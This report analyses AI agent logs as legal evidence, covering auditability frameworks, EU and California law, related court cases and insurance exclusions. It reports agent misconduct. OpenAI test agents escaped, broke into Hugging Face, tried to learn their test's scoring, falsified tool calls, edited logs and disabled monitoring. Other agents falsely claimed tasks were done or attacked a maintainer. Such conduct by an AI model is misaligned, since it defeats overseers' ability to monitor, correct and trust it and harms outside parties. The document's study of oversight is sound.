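Nian and colleagues, whose *Auditable Agents* appeared in April 2026, start from the verdict an auditor should be able to give and work back to the evidence it requires. They divide auditability, which they keep separate from auditing and accountability, into five properties and propose ways to measure each one:

| Property | Auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
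| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log, and share of the necessary fields kept for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of stages recorded, such as retries and approvals, and the amount of activity missing |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Share of rules that the log can settle |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility |
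| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Level of protection against changes |

Recoverability needs two measures, coverage and fidelity, because a log can list every action but omit details an auditor needs. Suppose an agent makes 20 payments and the log lists all 20, so its coverage is 100%. An auditor needs five fields for each payment: the tool, the payee, the account, the amount and the result. If the log keeps only the tool and the result, its fidelity is 40%. A default export that omits tool inputs has roughly this weakness.

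The chain of responsibility runs from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started the task. If the clerk's agent had passed the invoice to a second agent, no one could tell from a log of the second agent's payment alone that the clerk had started the task.

A run counts as auditable only if it meets a minimum standard on every property, so strong protection against tampering can't make up for missing fields. But Nian and colleagues don't say where to set those minimums, so a deployer could set them low enough to call almost any log auditable. Their method also covers only rules that a machine can check, such as a requirement for approval above $5,000. It can't yet determine whether an email disclosed information that might identify a customer.

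Nian and colleagues took all their measurements with their own tools. One tool scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. They reason that a project with poor security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible, but they did not examine the records. Many of the findings may also be false alarms, since only 134 were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of the 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide powers.

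The test of their system for checking and recording tool calls is more convincing. The system blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that error rate, an agent making 1,000 harmless calls a day would produce about 12 false alarms that someone would have to review. The delay the system adds is a smaller burden, since it stayed under 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls and a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

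Nian and colleagues also tried to recover evidence when the logs are gone. Their method plants a faint statistical pattern in each agent's wording, so that an auditor with the key can work out which agent wrote what. In groups of four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, a separate measure of attribution was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. That might give an investigator a lead, but it is far too unreliable to prove which agent did something, and no such method can restore a payment amount that nobody recorded.

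The researchers have not yet run a complete audit of a working system, and they studied no commercial products. Their framework is a useful checklist, but nobody knows how many commercial agents would pass it.

Nian and colleagues propose that companies disclose the strengths and gaps of their logs by answering six questions on an Auditability Card. Five cover the properties in the table, and the sixth covers what happens when logs are missing or detached from the output they describe. On the sample card for their own system, they acknowledge that it does not record chains of delegation and has no built-in way to recover lost logs. A company might hesitate to be that candid, because a plaintiff could use the card to prove that the company knew what its log left out.

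### Emerging standards

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents lists auditability among ten principles for managing risk. It treats traceable identity as a separate principle, while Nian and colleagues include tracing responsibility in auditability. A plaintiff could cite the principles, though they are not law, to argue that a reasonable company would keep an auditable log. Bengio and colleagues also warn that better safety methods are not enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. Liability could provide such an incentive.

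A more detailed standard for logs, ISO/IEC 24970, is nearly finished. It sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had reached the final draft stage and that a related European standard was at an earlier stage. The final ballot opened on 28 August, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026). iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists June 2027 as the planned publication date of the European version, before the EU's delayed logging duties start to apply in December 2027.

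### How an opponent would attack a log

Engineers decide what a log will contain long before anyone sues, usually with debugging and cost in mind. ComplexDiscovery, a publication for lawyers and others who handle electronic evidence, gives the example of storing one request in 100. Sampling like this is a sensible way to diagnose a slow service, but it will probably miss a payment that later ends up in court. A company may also store a digital fingerprint of each prompt instead of the text. It can use the fingerprint to confirm that someone else's copy is genuine, but can't recover the prompt from it.

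Approvals are another weak point. The fictional payment log records when the manager approved the payment but not when the manager opened the screen, so it doesn't show whether the manager studied the screen for five minutes or clicked at once. A deployer that relies on human approval as its main safeguard should expect an opponent to ask how long the review took.

The order of events can be just as hard to prove. If the approval system's clock runs ten seconds behind the payment system's, a payment made five seconds before its approval will seem to have come after it. Numbering or chaining entries settles their order within one log, but not between two logs that separate companies keep.

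An opponent may also ask which model acted and on whose orders. If the log names only the product and the developer has since updated the model behind it, an expert can't be sure of testing the right version. The log may also misidentify the person giving orders. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents running on OpenClaw. They found, among other weaknesses, that an outsider could impersonate an agent's owner. A log that copied the displayed name would list the impostor's instructions as the owner's.

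Websites also have trouble identifying agents. Of the 30 agents in the index, seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check, while six presented themselves as ordinary browsers. Staufer and colleagues found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, which lets a website verify where they came from. Without a signature or something similar, an online shop may be unable to prove that an agent placed an order, or which agent it was.

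A digital signature can prove that nobody has changed an entry since the system signed it, but not that the entry was true. Several of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied said they had finished tasks when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Those agents could also edit their own memory and instruction files. A log should therefore take the result of a payment from the bank, not from the agent's summary, and the agent should not be able to write to where the log is stored.

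A single payment by an agent may leave records with the deployer, the model developer, the maker of the payment tool and the bank, each of which keeps them for its own length of time. Cowork gives every event that follows from one prompt a shared identifier, which makes the events easier to link, but a bank would not normally store that identifier with the payment. Nian and colleagues list reaching a joint verdict from several partial records as an unsolved problem.

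An agent's written reasoning may not show the true cause of its action, because nothing guarantees that the action depends on the reasons it wrote down. The agent with the forged invoice might have written that it had checked the supplier's details, and then copied the account number from the invoice as it would have done anyway. A better test is to run the agent again with one input changed. If it pays the same account when the supplier's record is missing, that record probably played no part in the decision. The test requires the same version of the model and all of its original inputs. It also takes many runs, because an agent can respond differently to the same input.

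### What the Hugging Face records established

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were not commercially deployed, but the incident is a rare case in which outsiders read the logs and published their findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two employees of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. It also gave them the contents of an unauthorised message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

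The investigators established from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators could also trace the order of the main events and read the reasoning of agents that had recognised the attack as outside their task. The attack's main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

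They also had a good way to check how complete the records were. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. Other gaps were harder to close:

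| Weakness in the records | What it left uncertain |
|---|---|
| Transcripts gave no times for individual actions | METR had to estimate the times, and could check its method against only 20 exact ones |
| Most transcripts lacked a small part of the activity | Some actions are lost, and an unknown number of transcripts end early |
| At least 96 transcripts contained falsified tool calls | METR found only small experiments but could not rule out subtler cases |
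| OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access | METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not exclude it |

In the falsified entries, the transcript showed one command while the system ran another. Signing the transcripts would not have solved this, because the system could have signed the false entry. A record that another company holds is a better check. For example, the transcripts and Hugging Face's account agree on when the agents lost access. Some agents also tried to edit or delete log files in their own workspace, but OpenAI kept the main transcripts elsewhere, which is a good reason to store logs where agents can't reach them.

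The investigators could not read all the records themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI supplied free. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. The reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Few plaintiffs could pay for an analysis on this scale, so a company could disclose all its records and still leave its opponent unable to use them.

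The investigators could read the reasons the agents had written down, but they could not test them by rerunning the internal model under different circumstances, because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder, METR recommends a wider inquiry that would also try to trace the behaviour back to the model's training. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

OpenAI had a lot of control over what outsiders saw. At first it provided about 285 transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR significantly expanded and revised its report after two more visits and access to much more data. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that it considered the risk that companies would stop inviting investigators when it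 made some of its decisions about wording and redaction.

The agreed scope left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how it handled its own investigation. The report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did, but it offers little evidence on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, which is the more important question in a case like California's suit over the break-in. A plaintiff could seek the missing material through discovery, where OpenAI would not choose the questions.

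### Why developers say they log

Developers mostly give practical reasons for logging. Anthropic says Claude Code saves local transcripts so that users can resume their work, and Anthropic's *Monitoring* presents the export as a way to track usage, costs and tool activity. For Cowork, Anthropic recommends exporting events to monitor security, investigate incidents, and analyse cost and performance. It also offers business customers a separate audit trail for compliance that lets them attribute each session to a user. Vaughan calls Codex CLI's record of approvals critical for security audits.

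These reasons do not include lawsuits. But records kept for security and compliance are also useful in court, and a company worried about lawsuits would have little reason to say so in instructions for customers.

The most direct argument about litigation is in a model essay that ComplexDiscovery published as a debating exercise. It calls an agent's log "the first draft of its operator's defense" and argues that the people who set retention periods have often heard about the cost of discovery. In the simulated questioning that follows, the tutor accepts that a log reflects its designers' choices but rejects the essay's claim about motives. The tutor has the better case, because early deletion also saves storage and protects privacy.

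Anthropic's 30-day retention periods fit the economic model's prediction that deployers would keep detailed logs and delete them early, though privacy alone could explain them. When consumers allow training on their data, Anthropic keeps it for five years instead, to support model development and safety improvements. Fear of discovery would be a reason to delete that data quickly too, so its usefulness seems to have mattered more. However, people who refuse training probably also want their data deleted sooner, which may explain part of the difference.

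On this evidence, agent logs look more like the first truck computers, which carriers bought largely to run their businesses, than like dashcams. To isolate the effect of litigation, researchers would need to compare how companies' records changed after a legal threat with how similar companies' records changed over the same period. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, is one possible case. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened to sue because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. If Comet began to identify itself soon afterwards and comparable browser agents did not, that would be better evidence of legal pressure than developers' statements about their motives.

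## Laws and lawsuits that reach AI agent records

The law can affect companies' record-keeping in two ways. It can require a log, as American law requires electronic logging device (ELD) records from truckers, or it can make logs optional but put companies without them at a disadvantage if somebody sues. The European Union has adopted both approaches for AI, but neither applied as of the first week of December 2026. American companies face general litigation rules, a new California statute and a few court rulings, most of them about chatbots.

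### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 reserves many of its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of how people use them, and the Act lists these uses in an annex that includes hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Others are safety components of products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. Three provisions deal with logs:

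| Provision | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider (usually the developer) | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | The same, for the logs the deployer controls |

Article 12 describes what logs are for but mostly doesn't specify which fields they must contain. Logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use. Only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, has a list of required fields, which include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a company could argue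 that a log without the full content of each tool call is enough.

Six months is also the minimum for ELD records. That is much longer than the 30 days Claude Code keeps transcripts by default, but shorter than the time most injured people have to sue. Data protection law can override the minimum, and a system's purpose can call for longer storage.

The duties would cover the employer whose agent wrongly rejected 300 applicants, because the annex includes software that filters job applications. They probably would not cover the bookkeeping firm whose agent paid a forged invoice, or most coding agents. Besides record storage, Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them and assign competent people to oversee them. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

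The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for safety components. The EU postponed them through amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for safety components. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly.

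The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change, and its recitals attribute it to late technical standards and delays in setting up national bodies to check compliance. Both made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. This explanation is believable, since the European version of the logging standard is not due until mid-2027.

The same regulation takes AI in machinery, such as factory robots, out of the full high-risk regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery rules, including the provider's duty to keep logs under Article 19. The list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26(6), so a factory that uses such a machine may not have the same duty to keep logs as the machine's maker.

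ComplexDiscovery notes that Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. In principle, a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation 16 months before the employer has to keep the logs that might supply one. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so the right probably doesn't cover much yet.

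### What a missing log could cost in Europe

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

That is hard when the manufacturer holds all the evidence, and courts in much of Europe have nothing like American discovery. Article 9 therefore lets a claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help a claimant who has to read transcripts as long as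 those in the Hugging Face case.

Under Article 10, if the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the defendant has to prove otherwise. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

Suppose a family asks an AI agent to free up space on a laptop and the agent deletes ten years of photographs. The Directive covers the loss of data that people don't use for work. The family shows the court its instruction and the empty folder, and the court orders the developer to produce the session log. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the developer hands over a log that the family's expert can't understand, the court can still presume a defect or a causal link, provided proving it is excessively difficult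 and the family shows it is likely.

If the developer never made a log, it has nothing at its disposal to disclose, so the presumption for refusing to disclose probably does not apply. The Directive's recitals partly fill this gap by treating a product as breaking a mandatory safety rule if it lacks the means to log its operation where the law requires logging. But a laptop assistant is not a high-risk system, so the AI Act does not require it to keep a log, and even high-risk systems will not have to keep one under the Act until December 2027 at the earliest. The delay to the AI Act has therefore delayed one of the strongest penalties for not logging.

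The Directive also leaves out much of the harm that office agents are likely to do. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Purely financial loss and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own, so the bookkeeping firm's client and the 300 rejected applicants would both need another legal basis. A deployer that only uses the product is generally not liable under the Directive.

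A separate proposal from 2022, the AI Liability Directive, would have let courts order deployers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence about those systems, and presume that a deployer that refused had breached its duty of care. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A claim against a European deployer now depends mainly on national law, which varies widely in how much evidence a claimant can demand.

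### California's bar on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault.

The statute makes logs more useful because the remaining defences depend on details, though it does not require anyone to keep a log or penalise anyone for lacking one. If the bookkeeping firm were sued in California, it could not argue in its defence that the agent had acted on its own, but it could argue that a forger had caused the loss. The stored invoice would support that argument, though the same log would show that the firm had the correct account number on file.

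AB 316 may not change many outcomes, since courts were already unlikely to accept autonomy as a complete excuse. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars for misleading a customer about bereavement fares.

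Yao points out that neither AB 316 nor California's SB 53 settles how to divide responsibility between user and developer. SB 53 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. A plaintiff could use these records, but they don't include a log of each agent's actions.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The *New York Times* and other news organisations sued OpenAI for copyright infringement over its use of their articles, and sought ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced the articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had chosen to delete, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. OpenAI objected that the order violated users' privacy, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

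OpenAI said that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose contracts provided for zero data retention. Customers with zero retention had no stored logs to preserve. The order thus protected existing evidence without requiring anyone to create more, as spoliation law does for truck video.

In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement that narrowed the order. OpenAI could resume deleting new conversations, with effect from 26 September, but had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts that the news organisations had identified.

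The two sides then fought over how much of this material OpenAI had to hand over. The news organisations had first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, arguing that the rest, more than 99.99%, were irrelevant. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. The judges thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access protected users well enough. They also accepted that conversations without copied articles could be relevant, because OpenAI might rely on them to argue that its use of the articles was fair.

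These rulings concerned a chatbot, and nobody claimed it had injured them. But the reasoning could easily extend to agents. An agent's log may contain emails, files and payments belonging to people who never agreed to use the agent, so the privacy objection would be stronger. The need for the log could also be stronger, because one session might be the only evidence of what went wrong. A court could meet both concerns by ordering the company to produce only that session, which is far less intrusive than producing 20 million conversations.

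### Privilege for conversations with AI

Two federal rulings in February 2026 dealt with people who had used AI to prepare for their own cases. In *United States v. Heppner*, a financial executive facing fraud charges had used the consumer version of Claude to work through his defence and sent the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York held that prosecutors could use the documents.

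Rakoff considered two protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data, so Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff held that it did not apply because Heppner had not acted at his lawyers' direction. He left open whether the answer would differ if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude.

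The court in *Warner v. Gilbarco* reached the opposite result. Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the company demanded records of her use of ChatGPT. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan refused to order her to produce them. He treated the records as work product and reasoned that she had not lost that protection by typing into ChatGPT, because a person generally loses it only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will get it.

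ComplexDiscovery calls the two decisions, made a week apart, a split. They differ on whether using a commercial AI service amounts to disclosure, but much of the difference in outcome comes from the facts. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, and the federal rule for civil cases protects material that a party prepares herself. Heppner was a criminal defendant who had lawyers and did not involve them. Neither decision binds other courts.

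Both cases concerned chatbots, and neither gives a deployer much help in withholding an ordinary agent log. A firm logs payments as part of paying its bills, not to get legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit. The rulings matter more for analysis done after an incident. If the bookkeeping firm's lawyer directs an AI system to analyse why the payment went wrong, the analysis has a good chance of being protected. If a manager instead pastes the log into a consumer chatbot and asks who was to blame, a court that follows Rakoff's ruling could let the other side read the answer.

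The firm might also need another log to claim privilege. ComplexDiscovery concludes in one of its simulated tutorials that a company does not lose privilege just because nobody can reconstruct what an agent did, but may be unable to prove that privilege applies. To show that the analysis was a lawyer's work, the firm would want a record of who started the analysis and on whose instructions.

### California's suit against OpenAI

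On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over agents that broke into Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was still testing them. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against activities that endanger the community. Neither claim requires California to show that it lost money.

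Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also claims that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. If that is right, records of the agents' activity were accumulating, as METR's later work with them showed, but nobody who could have stopped the attack was reading them or acting on them.

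Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI failed to provide the continuous and robust monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities. An AI company watching this case may improve its monitoring, or it may make vaguer promises, as one trucking executive described carriers doing in their safety policies.

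Bonta also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the suit cites OpenAI's finding in October that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. A company that never looked for such incidents could not have reported a count. Coaching records create the same problem for truck fleets, although a court might treat a company that never looked even more harshly.

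Part of the dispute is about records that OpenAI has not handed over. In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to the company. According to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), they directed OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, including the use of any other accounts or services. Such a letter is not a court order, but a company that receives one can hardly claim later that it could not have foreseen a lawsuit. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* presents the coalition's action as a demand for transparency and accountability as well.

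California served its own investigative subpoena at the end of September, in an investigation it had already announced (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (Focal News, 2026) reports a claim that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of the incidents. In these accounts, Bonta complains about access to records but does not accuse OpenAI of destroying any. OpenAI did give METR access, but on agreed terms that a subpoena would not offer the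 company.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

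Pusateri's first point resembles the appeal to industry custom that failed in *The T.J. Hooper*. It could still help OpenAI, because a court will want to know what better monitoring was available. According to Johnson, METR has testified to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. If no developer had a reliable method, Bonta would have to argue that OpenAI should have tested less dangerous models or used a more secure test environment.

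At a press conference, Bonta rejected the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). AB 316 is also based on rejecting that idea, but Pusateri's reply to Boone did not blame the agents.

The size of the civil penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. Headwaters Wire reports that California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. With two named defendants, 80 incidents counted as one violation each would bring the total to $400,000. If the court instead counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled about its safeguards, a million customers would bring the maximum to $5 billion. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he challenges and change how it operates. An order requiring live monitoring would affect safety more directly than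 a penalty.

The case is less than three weeks old, and no court has ruled on any of these allegations. The improvements Pusateri describes are also weak evidence of litigation's effect, because they followed an embarrassing and dangerous incident that would have given OpenAI reasons to act even if no state had threatened to sue.

### Dividing fault from a log

If a private person sued over an agent's mistake, a court might have to divide the blame among the user, the deployer and the developer. Yao's academic proposal would do this using the agent's log, but no court has adopted it. The Davos case, in which an agent agreed to a sponsorship while its user slept, shows how the method would work.

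Yao would have the court ask four questions about the harmful step:

- Does the log contain a goal that a person set?
- Do the agent's recorded plans or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the permissions the agent had?
- Did the agent do something irreversible, legally significant or harmful to outsiders without asking for confirmation?

In the Davos case, the user wanted a speaking slot or meetings. A sponsorship is a plausible way to get them, so the agent was pursuing his goal by a method he had not approved. Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. A customer who chooses the result but leaves the method to the contractor is generally not responsible for how the contractor does the work. If the log showed no connection between the goal and the harmful step, Yao would treat the agent as having abandoned the user's task and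 hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

The real case, as Yao describes it, has no separate deployer, so this example adds a hypothetical travel company that supplied the agent using a developer's model and software. The log entries below are invented, but their effect on who is at fault follows Yao's proposal.

| What the log shows | Effect on fault |
|---|---|
| The customer asked for a speaking slot or meetings and did not mention money | Reduces the customer's share |
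| After a specific warning, the customer let the agent sign contracts worth up to 30,000 francs without asking | Increases the customer's share |
| The travel company had removed the software's spending limit | Increases the deployer's share |
| The software asked for approval before card payments but not before emailed promises to pay | Increases the developer's share |
| The agent's messages to the sponsor's representative are missing | Counts against whichever company controlled the logging |

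Yao does not assign percentages, but a court that found the first, third and fourth entries in the log might put 60% of the fault on the travel company and 40% on the developer. The travel company would then pay €2,400 of the customer's loss of about €4,000, and the developer would pay €1,600. If the log also showed the customer's permission, the court might put half the fault on him, and he would bear €2,000 of the loss. One entry about a settings screen could therefore halve what the two companies owe, which gives both a strong reason to record what their customers agree to.

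Yao would not let a vague permission excuse everything an agent does. A customer who tells an agent to "send replies autonomously" has not agreed to let it make up damaging claims about other people. Yao also admits that users may start routinely approving every request without reading it. A log of those approvals would then protect the companies but no one else, as would a record of the manager approving the forged invoice from a screen that hid the account number.

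Yao's proposal is stricter than Rule 37(e), which allows an adverse inference only when existing records were lost intentionally. Yao would treat inadequate logging as evidence of a defective design. A court could then draw an adverse inference, or make the company that controlled the logging prove its case. That would put pressure on small deployers that use whatever logging their supplier provides, unless courts looked carefully at who controlled the logging.

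The comparison with contractors is weaker in this case because that rule usually decides whether a customer must pay an outsider whom the contractor has injured, but in Davos the customer lost the money. American courts also often refuse to let people recover purely financial losses through negligence claims, and limit them to what their contracts allow. The terms of service might therefore settle the case before a court reached Yao's four questions. The proposal fits better where an agent injures an outsider who has no contract with any of the companies.

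### Very few judgments

No published American judgment appears to have awarded damages to someone harmed by an AI agent that sends messages, runs code or makes payments. By comparison, ATRI's 2020 study drew on 451 trucking cases from 15 years.

The four cases that Yao analyses are fairly representative of those available. Two are court cases, and both concern chatbots. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge fined lawyers $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a companion chatbot for her son's suicide. A judge let the main claims proceed in 2025, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the case.

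The other two cases concern agents, and both come from public reports instead of judgments. One is the Davos case. In the other, a volunteer software maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution in February 2026, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its operator had reportedly given it minimal instructions and did not read the post before it was published. Yao expects the evidence in such a case to be scattered across configuration files, scheduled tasks, drafts, comments and the records of several platforms.

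Other lawsuits are related but don't fill the gap. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its shopping agent, but that dispute is about whether the agent may enter Amazon's site. The eight states that had already sued OpenAI allege that its chatbot harmed users. *Benavides v. Tesla* produced a large verdict involving software that was partly in control of a car, but driver-assistance software is quite different from an office agent. There may also be unpublished settlements and arbitrations over agents, as there are in trucking.

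Courts have little experience with agent logs as evidence. At the end of August 2026, ComplexDiscovery had yet to report a court order that directly addressed how a party proves an agent log is authentic. It was also following proposed federal Rule 707, which would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability standards for expert witnesses. The rule would probably not cover a plain record that a payment took place, but it might cover an AI system's conclusion about who had authorised the payment.

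A company deploying agents in 2026 has only chatbot cases, truck cases and the opening allegations in California from which to guess what juries might award and which records will matter, whereas a fleet manager in 2019 could look up jury awards from hundreds of crashes and ask a lawyer which records had mattered. Better evidence may not come soon. The Werner case took ten and a half years from the crash to the final ruling, and at that pace a lawsuit over something an agent did in 2026 would end in 2037.

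## Insurance terms, contracts and retention policies for AI agents

Companies can react to expected lawsuits long before a court rules. An insurer can refuse to cover AI, a developer can cap what it owes its customers, and a deployer can delete its logs sooner.

### Insurers' exclusions

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkley's exclusion bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, as quoted in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Berkley could therefore refuse a claim if a plaintiff merely alleged that the company had used AI. AIG secured the option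 to use its own exclusion but has said that it has no current plans to do so.

Standard forms followed. The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes policy wording for American insurers to adopt, and its generative AI exclusions took effect in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them:

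| Form | Part of the cover | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Verisk's exclusion forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system able to "create content or responses", according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition covers almost any agent built on a language model. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, object that it groups systems that respond and then wait for the next prompt with agents that plan and act over long periods. Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting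 separate exclusions for agents, CSIS reports.

None of the three forms would make much difference to the bookkeeping firm whose agent paid a forged invoice, because its client lost money and general liability policies mostly cover injury and damage. The firm would claim on its errors and omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes. Berkley wrote its exclusion for that kind of policy and others. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion also applies when a policyholder fails to identify content that somebody else made with AI. If the forger had used AI to produce the invoice, the firm could lose its cover even if a human clerk had paid it.

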